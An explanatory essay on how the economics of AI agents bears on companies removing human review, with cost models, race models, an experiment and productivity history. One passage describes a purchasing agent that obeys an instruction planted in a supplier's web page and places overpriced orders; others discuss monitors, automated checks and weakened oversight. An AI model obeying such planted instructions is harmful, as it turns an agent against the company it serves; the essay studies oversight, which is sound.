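# Whether economic returns to AI agents will drive or delay risky autonomous deployment

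## AI agents, permissions and what autonomy is worth to a company

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that uses tools to take actions such as running code, editing files, sending messages or making payments, whereas a chatbot only returns text for a person to read. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, uses much the same definition. Companies that use agents have to decide how much the agents may do before a person checks their work, and that decision depends partly on money. Large gains could lead managers to give agents wider permissions and check them less, while slow or doubtful gains could delay such changes. Some of the agents' mistakes will affect people outside the company.

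A company that runs an online shop might install an agent to fix software faults. When an error report comes in, the agent reads it, searches the code for the cause, edits a file, runs the tests and sends the repaired version to the live site, which engineers call production. At first an engineer approves each step. Some months later the company lets the agent work alone overnight, and the engineers find the repairs in the morning.

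An agent's permissions are what the company allows it to reach or do, including which files, accounts, money and live systems it can use. Autonomy is the share of the agent's actions that no person reviews before they take effect. An agent can have much of one and little of the other. An agent with access to the customer database has wide permissions even if an engineer approves each query, while an agent that edits a scratch copy of the code all night without review has complete autonomy and almost no permissions. Oversight means any way in which people, or automated checks acting for them, can see, stop or correct the agent. An engineer who watches a log and can halt the agent exercises oversight without approving anything, and Anthropic argues that effective oversight depends on being able to intervene when it matters. Risky autonomous deployment is letting an agent act unreviewed where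 an error could do serious or irreversible harm, as when the shop lets its agent change the live payment system overnight with nobody watching.

Autonomy in this sense depends on how an agent is set up, not on the software itself, so the same agent can have none during the day and a great deal at night. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. If that is right, costs and returns can influence how much autonomy a company gives its agents.

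Companies are divided over whether to let AI agents make production changes without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports an August survey by the technology outlet VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, 32% already let certain low-risk agents or changes reach production without human review, 24% are building towards it, and 42% expect to keep human review for the foreseeable future. The 140 respondents were self-selected from VentureBeat's readers and panel, so the figures are better evidence that companies disagree than of how many hold each position.

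A company can also give an agent more autonomy while keeping some oversight. In the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check decides whether an action may go ahead, instead of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default on several plans in August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

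### Measured returns, expected returns and the return to autonomy

A measured return is a gain that shows up in output, revenue, cost or productivity data. For the shop, it might be more faults closed per week or fewer hours of lost trading. An expected return is a gain that decision-makers believe will come, whether or not anyone has measured it. For example, a director may be convinced that ten engineers with agents will soon do the work of thirty. Managers set permissions and budgets based on expected returns, and measurements come later, if at all.

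*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) reports that Adobe, Freeport-McMoRan, Kyndryl and Salesforce are finding that agents pay off when companies deploy fewer of them, choose their uses more carefully, measure outcomes strictly and redesign the work around them. Economists call spending on such redesign, and on the training, data and controls a technology needs before it pays off, complementary investment.

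The return to autonomy is the extra net gain from letting an agent act without review, compared with the same agent under review. It differs from both sorts of return above. Suppose the shop's agent, with an engineer approving each step, takes an hour to repair a fault that used to take a day. The shop then gets most of the gain while a person is still checking. Removing the review can save only the time and money spent on it, and allows whatever harm it would have prevented. A company can therefore gain a lot from agents and still have little reason to stop reviewing them.

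### The cost of reviewing and the cost of not reviewing

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple model of this trade-off. Let a stand for autonomy, running from 0, where a person reviews every action, to 1, where nobody reviews any. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action. Most of c is verification cost, the time and money needed to check whether the agent's work is right, but it can also take in the value of work that waits in the meantime. Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action, meaning the chance of an error multiplied by the damage. The last quantity, β, measures how strongly errors spread. The expected cost per action is then

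T(a) = c(1−a) + ha(1+βa)

The term c(1−a) is the cost of review, which shrinks as autonomy grows. The term ha(1+βa) is the harm from unreviewed actions, which grows faster than autonomy because a mistake does more damage when nobody checks the actions that follow from it. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a planted instruction to ignore a rival's quotes. The agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order. In the shop, the equivalent is a wrong diagnosis at midnight on which the agent has based six more repairs by dawn.

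To find the cheapest level of autonomy, consider letting a few more actions go unreviewed. The company saves c on each and takes on extra harm of h + 2βha. That extra harm rises with a, and the cost is lowest where it equals the saving:

a* = (c−h)/(2βh)

The formula applies only when harm (h) is between c/(1+2β) and the review cost (c). If h is at least as large as c, the company should review everything. If h is below c/(1+2β), the formula gives a number above 1, and reviewing nothing costs the least. Darapaneni and colleagues write that full autonomy does not pay even when harm is below review cost, but that is too strong. When β is 1, full autonomy pays once harm falls below a third of review cost.

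For the shop's agent, we can measure everything in units of one review, so c = 1. If h = 0.6 and β = 1, then a* is 0.4 divided by 1.2, or about 0.33, and the engineers should approve two out of three actions. The table shows the effect of changing one quantity at a time.

| Case | c | h | β | Cheapest autonomy (a*) | Cost if people review everything | Cost at a* | Cost if people review nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
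| Starting point | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.20 |
| Review costs more | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Errors do less harm | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Errors spread more | 1 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.80 |

These figures are invented to illustrate the problem, as are the book's own. With β at 1.5, Darapaneni and colleagues give an optimum of 0.78 for an agent whose harm they put at a third of review cost. A ratio of exactly one third gives 0.67, while 0.78 matches a ratio of 0.3. Their other interior optimum, 0.08 for a ratio of 0.8, is correct.

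At the starting point, autonomy saves little. The best mix of reviewed and unreviewed actions costs 0.93 per action, about 7% less than the 1.00 for reviewing every action. When the review cost c rises by half, the saving rises fivefold, from 0.07 to 0.34. In general the saving equals (c−h)²/(4βh), so it grows with the square of the gap between review cost and harm. T(a) leaves out the benefit of having the agent at all, since the company gets that benefit with or without review. But a more productive agent makes every hour of waiting for approval more expensive, which raises c, and this is the main way productive agents could put pressure on oversight.

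There are good reasons to expect c to behave this way. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical study of offices where people check AI drafts, counts the delay to other queued tasks against each review. A draft that looks safe enough is therefore not worth checking, and the threshold depends on how much other work is waiting. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, similarly reports that approving every command becomes the bottleneck for programmers once agents' sessions run for hours or multiply in parallel. Vorwerck writes for Anthropic, which sells a product meant to solve this problem, but it is hard to dispute that one engineer would struggle to approve every command from a dozen simultaneous agents.

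A shortage of reviewers can raise autonomy even when the price of a review doesn't change. Say the shop's agent takes 1,500 actions a week and the engineers have time to review 1,000, which is the ideal two-thirds. If the agent's output doubles and the team stays the same size, autonomy rises to 0.67 without anyone deciding to raise it. The cost per action is then back at 1.00, the same as if people approved everything, so the company gains nothing from the autonomy. It would do better to hire reviewers or run the agent less.

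It also matters whether the company can grant partial autonomy or must choose between all and none. Suppose a manager must require approval either for every action or for none. When c is 1, the manager should require it for every action, which costs 1.00, compared with 1.20 for requiring none. When c is 1.5, approving every action costs 1.50, so the manager should require no approval, which still costs 1.20. The ideal autonomous share rises from a third to three-quarters, but actual autonomy jumps from zero to one.

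Lower harm raises a* as much as more expensive review does. The agent may make fewer errors, but the company can also reduce h without changing the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues break expected harm into the probability of failure, the value exposed, the authority the agent holds and how far an error spreads before someone catches it. Two of these four, they note, are choices about governance. If the shop removes the agent's access to the payment system, h falls and the shop can sensibly let the agent do more of its remaining work alone, so narrow permissions can go together with high autonomy. Quick detection and an easy way to undo changes affect β, and doubling β halves the cheapest level of autonomy.

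A single value of a also doesn't suit everything an agent does. Correcting a spelling mistake on a help page and altering the table of customer orders are both software repairs, but their values of h are very different. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore set a level of autonomy for each class of action, fixed at zero wherever the law requires a human decision. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) models the cost of each individual decision. There, passing a decision to a person costs more than letting the agent make it, but each wrong decision the agent makes alone incurs a penalty, so the case for human review is strongest at the steps where the agent is most likely to err.

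### What the model leaves out

The formula treats c, h and β as known, but Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters for a working deployment. Testing before release is an unreliable guide to them. In the survey Plumb reports, 61% of respondents whose organisations run such tests had seen an agent or other AI feature pass and then cause a failure that reached customers within the past year. Misjudging h is costly, especially underestimating it. If the shop believes h is 0.4 when it is 0.6, it sets autonomy at 0.75 and pays 1.04 per action, more than it would under full review. If it makes the opposite mistake, it pays 0.84 instead of the 0.78 it could have paid, which is still less than under full review.

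Rare disasters make h especially hard to estimate. An average harm of 0.6 could come from small, frequent errors, or from one action in 100,000 that destroys the order records at a cost equal to 60,000 reviews. If it comes from the rare disaster, a company that has let its agent take 50,000 unreviewed actions has a 61% chance of having seen nothing go wrong. It would then estimate h at zero from its records, and the formula would lead it to review nothing. Even an accurate average is a poor guide for a firm that one such loss would bankrupt, since the firm cannot rely on savings from years without a disaster to cover it. A company's estimate of h also covers only damage the company pays for, so it omits external harm, which falls on other people.

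The model also assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, which is generous to reviewers. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one approval request had been replaced with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Engineers protecting their own shop may do better, since the testers had none of their own work at stake. If reviewers stop only a share q of the harm, the cheapest level of autonomy becomes (c−qh)/(2βh). With q at the testers' 13.6%, it rises from 0.33 to 0.77 at the starting values. Poor review strengthens the case for dropping review about as much as expensive review does, but it equally strengthens the case for replacing it with something better. In the model, an automated check that removed 89% of h would bring the shop to full autonomy. But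 the 89% comes from commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, and the check may catch fewer mistakes that look like ordinary work, such as a wrong price or a subtly broken refund rule.

### Four views of where the returns will lead

People who expect high returns to lead companies to drop oversight are in effect predicting that productive agents will raise c and better models will lower h until the cheapest level of autonomy is close to 1. Others expect slow returns to delay autonomous deployment, because agents that are not yet profitable put little upward pressure on c and managers will not risk live systems without having measured h. They can point to computers, whose benefits Robert Solow could not find in the productivity statistics of 1987. A more pessimistic view is that disappointing returns push companies to remove human checks, because c appears in the payroll every month while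 h and β go unseen until something breaks. Those who think profit rewards careful oversight hold that h and β are large, that companies bear enough of the damage to notice, and that investing in lower c, h and β earns more than companies would save by skipping checks.

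## The view that high returns will lead companies to drop oversight

A company that earns a lot from its agents wants them to do more work, which someone then has to check. People who expect companies to drop oversight argue that agents get cheaper and faster every year while human reviewers do not. They add that a company that keeps its checks fears losing customers to one that drops them. Each argument could hold without the other, since a monopolist would still face the cost of checking, and companies with rivals would still feel pressure to drop checks that cost little.

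### Cheap work and expensive checking

The most developed version of the cost argument comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In the simpler form of their model, they arrange all tasks from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1) and give each task two costs. The cost of having an agent do it is

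c_A(i) = i/K

where K combines computing power with the knowledge available to the agent. The cost of verifying the result is

c_H(i) = w·t(i)/S

Here w is an expert's wage, t(i) is the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, and S is the experience of the person checking. That time can range from milliseconds for a coding error to years for an investment in a start-up. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. S grows only as people practise, unlike K, which grows with every new data centre.

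An agent can take over a task once the cost of automating it, c_A, falls below the wage. People can afford to check the task if the cost of checking it, c_H, is below B, the most that anyone will pay for the check. Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks that agents can take over and the share that people can afford to check. The danger lies in tasks that agents can do cheaply but people cannot afford to check.

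Suppose agents can take over the easiest 40% of tasks and people can afford to check the easiest 50%. People can then check everything the agents do. If K doubles, agents can take over the easiest 80% of tasks, but people can still afford to check only the easiest 50%. Three-eighths of the agents' work then goes unchecked, even though nobody has lowered their standards.

Catalini and colleagues expect S to fall as well, because junior staff become experts by doing routine work that agents are taking over. Each correction an expert makes can also become training data for the next agent, which raises K. If S fell by a fifth in the example, and checking time rose in proportion to difficulty, people could check only 40% of tasks and half of the agents' work would go unchecked. As evidence, Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations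 exposed to AI. The decline is consistent with their account, but it measures only employment, and hiring fewer juniors would take years to cause a shortage of experienced reviewers.

### When unchecked work pays

A company that can't afford to check an agent's work could keep a person on the job instead. Catalini and colleagues argue that it uses the agent anyway because it bets that its own losses from failure will be smaller than the cost of checking, and it leaves the remaining risk to everyone else. Suppose a person costs w per task, an agent costs c_A, and checking the agent's work costs c_H. A checked agent then costs c_A + c_H, and an unchecked agent costs c_A + h, where h is the company's own expected loss from one unchecked task. The unchecked agent is the cheapest option when h is less than both c_H and w − c_A.

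The table uses invented figures for a task that costs 100 when a person does it, and assumes that a check prevents all harm.

| Case | Agent's cost | Cost of checking | Company's own expected loss | Checked agent | Unchecked agent | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive agent | 80 | 60 | 30 | 140 | 110 | Person |
| Cheap agent | 10 | 60 | 30 | 70 | 40 | Unchecked agent |
| Cheap agent, company pays for all harm | 10 | 60 | 150 | 70 | 160 | Checked agent |
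| The same, with costlier checking | 10 | 95 | 150 | 105 | 160 | Person |

When the agent's cost drops from 80 to 10, the company goes straight from employing a person to using an unchecked agent, even though the cost of checking and the harm are unchanged. In its strongest form, the cost argument is that a high return to the agent can lead a company to replace the person and drop the check at the same time.

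A company's return can overstate the return to the economy. Suppose, with the same figures, that the full harm is 150 and the company pays 30 of it. Dropping the check saves the company 30 but raises the total cost to everyone from 70 to 160. Catalini and colleagues call such harmful output a "Trojan Horse" externality. It passes tests, meets targets and brings in revenue but fails to do what people wanted. In their model, it drains the economy's capital even as measured output rises.

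Costly checking therefore leads to unchecked work only if the company escapes enough of the harm. The formal model omits this condition. In it, companies deploy agents wherever they cost less than the wage, so the cost curves determine the unchecked share and no company weighs h. Catalini and colleagues' account of early adoption also gives some reason to doubt that companies will drop oversight. The first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. Companies that cared little about checking would have had less reason to start with these products.

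Companies may also replace human reviewers with automated checks, which get cheaper as computing does. Catalini and colleagues warn that an agent and a checker built in the same way will miss the same mistakes. They represent this as a penalty, which they assume is large but did not measure. Anthropic's test of auto mode showed that human review is also unreliable, but the test did not cover mistakes that look normal, where shared blind spots matter most.

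The proposed remedies are meant to change the terms in the formula. Better monitoring tools would shorten t by condensing an agent's behaviour into signals that an expert can read quickly. Simulated practice would protect S by giving junior staff the experience that routine work used to provide. Developers could also design agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight weakens. Liability rules would raise the company's own loss in the example from 30 to 150, making the checked agent the cheapest choice.

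Catalini and colleagues would also limit the number of agents according to how well people can check them. If half of the agents' work goes unchecked and a tenth of that departs from what people intended, 5% of all the work is harmful. Halving the unchecked share would let a company run twice as many agents within the same limit on harm.

### Races in which safety slows a company down

The argument about rivals usually starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e, called enmity,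 measures how much a team minds losing.

If two teams know each other's skill and the leader, ahead by Δ, chooses safety s, the other team can let the leader win and expect a payoff of s(1−e), where e is enmity. It can instead win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Cutting is better whenever es is greater than Δ, so the leader cannot keep its lead with a safety level above Δ/e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. If the lead also doubles to 0.4, safety rises to 1.

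*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes from this work that it can be rational for every team to cut safety even when that makes a calamity likely, and that teams can create more risk when they know more about their position in the race. The formula helps explain the second point, because two teams have the strongest reason to cut safety when they discover they are almost level.

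*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, firms race once the market exceeds a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Higher expected returns from a bigger market can therefore push companies into a race they would all be better off without.

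### When shared danger makes companies slow down

The risk of disaster can also lead competing firms to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance their capabilities, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each extra unit of capability raises a firm's own profit by α and lowers its rival's by β, where α is larger than β.

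Racing instead of keeping pace with safety adds 1 − g to a firm's speed. If both firms race, profits therefore grow faster by (1−g)(α−β). If the rival is going to race anyway, a firm that joins in gains (1−g)α compared with holding back. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two gains with a single measure of the risk from racing, the effective hazard:

- Below (1−g)(α−β), the firms race and cannot sustain a lasting slowdown.
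- Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable outcomes.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing remains stable and unconditional racing does not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At an effective hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace together. But in Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 by racing against a rival that always races, and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up and then resumes racing. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9, because a firm gains less by running ahead of the research.

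In this middle range, a firm wants to slow down if its rival will too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the common description of AI competition as one. Some AI executives talk as though they were in the middle range. Asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied "I think so", according to Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026).

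Secrecy makes such restraint harder. A firm that can develop in private for some time before its rival notices can build a lead that the rival's reaction cannot undo. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate risk, pacing survives only if the delay before rivals notice is short enough. At high risk, both pacing and racing can survive any delay. Outside inspectors who report on internal progress could therefore help firms to slow down, even if the firms care as much about profit as before.

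### How much of the race comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two reasons for racing. A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. It also counts only its own share of the danger it creates, because a catastrophe would destroy its rivals' stakes as well. Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. For N labs, the answer is

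Nr + κ(N−1)π

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the requirement is about 8.3% a month. The prize accounts for 7.5 points of that. A common rule that bound every lab would require only 0.25%, since moving all the labs together leaves their odds of winning unchanged.

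Gan applies this to a period in which AI goes from automating software engineering for AI research to surpassing human experts in every field.

| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Early arrival earns no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
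| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, removing the prize for speed closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger from its own research, removing the prize closes only 39% of the gap. The percentages differ because the prize and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects, so the share due to each depends on which is removed first.

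These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the labs would spend 50% on research. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, the prize explains either 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. If that risk is below about 12%, the labs would spend more than half on research even with no prize for arriving first. The labs would therefore still race at low risk, but the claim that the prize drives the race would be weaker.

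Gan also finds that safety measures can be partly self-defeating, because labs respond to them by racing harder. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk only from 75% to 54%. Gan argues that, for the same reason, the White House accord of September 2026 would not slow the race. Under that accord, six AI and chip companies accepted safety audits but no limit on speed.

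The models differ on how additional rivals affect risk-taking. In Gan's main version, each added lab makes the others race harder, whereas Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that adding players beyond two reduces recklessness. The models also give different impressions of how much one careful company can achieve. UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, describes a model in which a company's credible promise to go slower leads competitors to slow down too. Competitors also slow down in Gan's model, but one lab adopting the coordinated pace reduces industry risk by only 27% as much as a common rule would.

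All of these models concern companies that develop AI, and they apply imperfectly to companies that use agents. In the models, a catastrophe hits every competitor. But if an online shop's agent destroys its order records, rival shops gain customers, so the shop has reason to be careful even without an agreement with them. If the agent instead leaks customers' data and the shop escapes most of the harm, neither the shop nor its rivals have much reason to hold back. The restraint that Fudenberg and Koh find at high risk depends on companies suffering the disaster themselves.

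### What people did in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested the theory on people. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Participants played in pairs, each acting as a company in a technology race. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. The player in front won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

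Unsafe moves carried a risk only for a player who won or tied. That player could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of Unsafe moves to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Even in the 90% group, a few Unsafe moves could raise a player's average score considerably. In a nine-round game where both players otherwise chose Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the whole prize with a 10% risk of losing everything. The player would average about 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie.

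Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered predictions was confirmed. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That group had a different mix of nationalities, and its difference from the other groups was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for participants' backgrounds.

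The paper's title claims more than the data support. The finding about players who lagged comes from later, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (a coefficient of −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). The result is not statistically significant when the analysis excludes each player's first move (p = 0.113). The pattern also reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, with players who were ahead becoming more likely to choose Unsafe again.

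The rival's last move was a better predictor of a player's choice. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it, depending on the analysis. This too is an association, since each choice also reflects what happened earlier in the game.

Copying is the result most likely to carry over to companies, but the game made it unusually easy. Players saw every move their rival made, whereas a company sees a competitor's products and prices but seldom learns how many actions by the competitor's agents go unreviewed. Players also risked only a few pounds over about 20 minutes, and they had no customers, lawyers or regulators to answer to. Losers paid nothing for their Unsafe moves, which made catching up look cheaper than it would be for a company, whose agent can cause losses whether or not the company leads its market. However, companies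 can sometimes pass their losses on to others, which players could not do.

### Whether speed wins, and whether skipping checks buys speed

The experiment made Unsafe moves faster by design, and the race models assume an advantage for whoever arrives first or gets further ahead. An opponent of this view can reasonably ask for evidence of both assumptions, because unless they hold, competition gives a company no reason to drop its checks.

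Gan's results depend heavily on κ, which measures how much customers reward being early. With κ at 0.075, a lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Halving κ cuts research from 50% of computing power to 8%, so a moderate change in κ removes most of the race. Many companies that use agents probably face weaker races than AI labs do, because a shop that repairs its website a day sooner seldom wins the whole market.

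How much speed a company gains by skipping checks depends partly on how long the rest of the work takes. Suppose a repair to the shop's website takes nine hours and then waits one hour for approval. Dropping the approval lets the shop finish 11% more repairs in the same time. If an agent cuts the nine hours to one, dropping the approval doubles the number of repairs. The best reply in defense of the view is therefore that the more productive the agent is, the more speed a company gains by removing review.

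Mistakes reduce the time saved by skipping approval. If 5% of unreviewed repairs go wrong in ways an engineer would have caught, and each mistake takes 30 hours to fix, that adds an average of an hour and a half per repair. The shop would then be slower than if it had kept the approval. At the same error rate, it would break even if each mistake took 20 hours to fix.

However, the shop gets the extra speed immediately but suffers for its mistakes only when they are discovered. If that takes a year, the shop will look faster than its careful competitors for that year, and customers may have switched to it by then.

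## The view that slow returns will delay autonomous deployment

Agents put pressure on companies to reduce oversight only if they are productive. People who expect a delay think most companies won't see large gains for years, because powerful technologies have often taken decades to pay off. In the cost model, a company that earns little from its agent also loses little when the agent's work waits for approval. If that lowers the cost of a review from 1 to 0.7, with h still at 0.6 and β at 1, the cheapest level of autonomy falls from 0.33 to 0.08.

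### Solow's remark about computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow observed that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, note that the computer era was then about two decades old.

Economists offered several explanations. The statistics might have missed real gains, such as better service. Companies might have needed time to learn how to use computers. Computers might have helped some companies take profits from others without adding to total output. Or the gains might have been small, perhaps because managers bought computers that did not pay for themselves.

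Companies would have a reason to wait only if the gains were delayed or small. If the statistics miss real gains, managers may still see them in their own accounts. If computers mostly redistributed profits, each company had reason to buy them even though the economy as a whole gained nothing. Agents could create the same incentive, so companies may want to deploy them quickly even when national figures are weak.

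US labour productivity growth then sped up. Output per hour worked rose by nearly 3.0% a year from 1995 to 2004, according to an August 2026 essay by Chad Syverson for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. After that boom it was hard to argue that computers had achieved nothing, and the idea of a lag gained support.

The boom did not settle the argument. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that the boom came largely from making computers and other durable goods, with little sign of gains among the companies that used them. Growth then fell to about 1.5% a year in the 2010s. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, a 2022 talk on the joint research, Syverson counted slowdowns after 2004 in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. In a 2026 primer on the economics of AI, Krugman still asks why the payoff from information technology came so late and lasted only about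 ten years.

### How factories gained from electric motors

The best-known case for a lag is *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor, kept the shafts and belts, and gained little.

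The larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put up lighter single-storey buildings and stop one machine without stopping the others. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe this history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They add that factories also had to change how they hired workers, trained them and controlled production, and that they could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

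Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. The benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Some of the delay in electrifying factories made business sense, because an owner with a sound building and a working steam engine had little reason to scrap them. Industries that were building new factories anyway electrified sooner. A start-up that builds its business around agents today is in a similar position to those industries, since it has no old way of working to replace.

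### Computers and the companies that reorganised

Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked for the effects of computers in data on individual companies, because national averages could obscure them. Using data on 367 large US companies from 1987 to 1991, *Paradox Lost?* (1996) estimated that an extra dollar of computer capital added about 81 cents of output a year. That figure doesn't subtract depreciation, which is high for computers, and it may be too high if successful companies simply bought more computers. Even so, the estimate was hard to reconcile with the idea that computers added nothing to output.

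In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Brynjolfsson and Hitt then tested for a lag using data from 527 large companies. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to output as expected from their cost. Over five to seven years, their contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the difference to organisational changes that companies made alongside their investment in computers.

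Timothy Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2002) studied those changes by surveying about 400 large companies on how they organised work. Companies with more computers tended to have better-educated staff and to leave more decisions to individuals and teams. Computers also contributed more to output in companies that worked this way. In a 1998 article, Brynjolfsson and Hitt estimated that companies with both computers and decentralised work were about 5% more productive than companies with neither. Companies that bought computers without reorganising could end up worse off.

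These studies support the idea of a lag but offer less reassurance about what follows it. Companies made computers profitable partly by moving decisions away from senior managers. If agents become profitable in a similar way, companies may have to move decisions to the agents, and autonomy would rise as the gains arrived. The comparison is imperfect because the companies in these studies gave the decisions to skilled people.

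### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that a new technology can make productivity look worse before it looks better. A company has to invest in redesigning its work and training its staff, and accountants usually record the cost of that investment but not the asset it creates.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year. The company moves five of them to redesigning its processes, and output falls to 95. Statisticians still count 100 workers, so measured productivity falls by 5%. They would have counted a warehouse as output if the five had built one, but they don't count the redesign. If the redesign is valued at its cost of 5 units, true output is still 100.

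The next year all 100 workers make 110 units. Measured productivity rises about 16%, from 0.95 units per worker to 1.10. But the redesigned process also helps produce those units, and nobody counts it as an input. If a year's use of it is worth 2 units, total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs) is really about 1.08.

| Period | Measured output | True output | Measured total factor productivity | True total factor productivity |
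|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the redesign | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| During the redesign | 95 | 100 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| After the redesign | 110 | 110 | 1.10 | 1.08 |

Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a letter J. For one type of equipment, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give the error in the growth rate as

g* − g = (λ/z − 1)(zI/Y)(g_I − g_K)

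Here g* is true growth in total factor productivity and g is measured growth. z is the price of a unit of equipment, and λ is what the unit is worth once the company has installed it and done the necessary training and redesign. The middle term, zI/Y, is spending on the equipment as a share of output. The last term is the growth rate of investment, g_I, minus that of the capital stock, g_K.

Suppose every dollar of AI equipment needs two dollars of unrecorded redesign, so that λ/z is 3, and spending on equipment is 2% of output. While investment grows by 30% a year and the capital stock by 5%, measured growth is too low by 2 × 0.02 × 0.25, or 1 percentage point. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock grows by 20%, measured growth is 0.6 points too high. Once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error in measured growth disappears, even if companies continue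 to spend on redesign.

The errors can be large and last a long time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software. They estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, so the gap was still widening decades after companies began buying computers.

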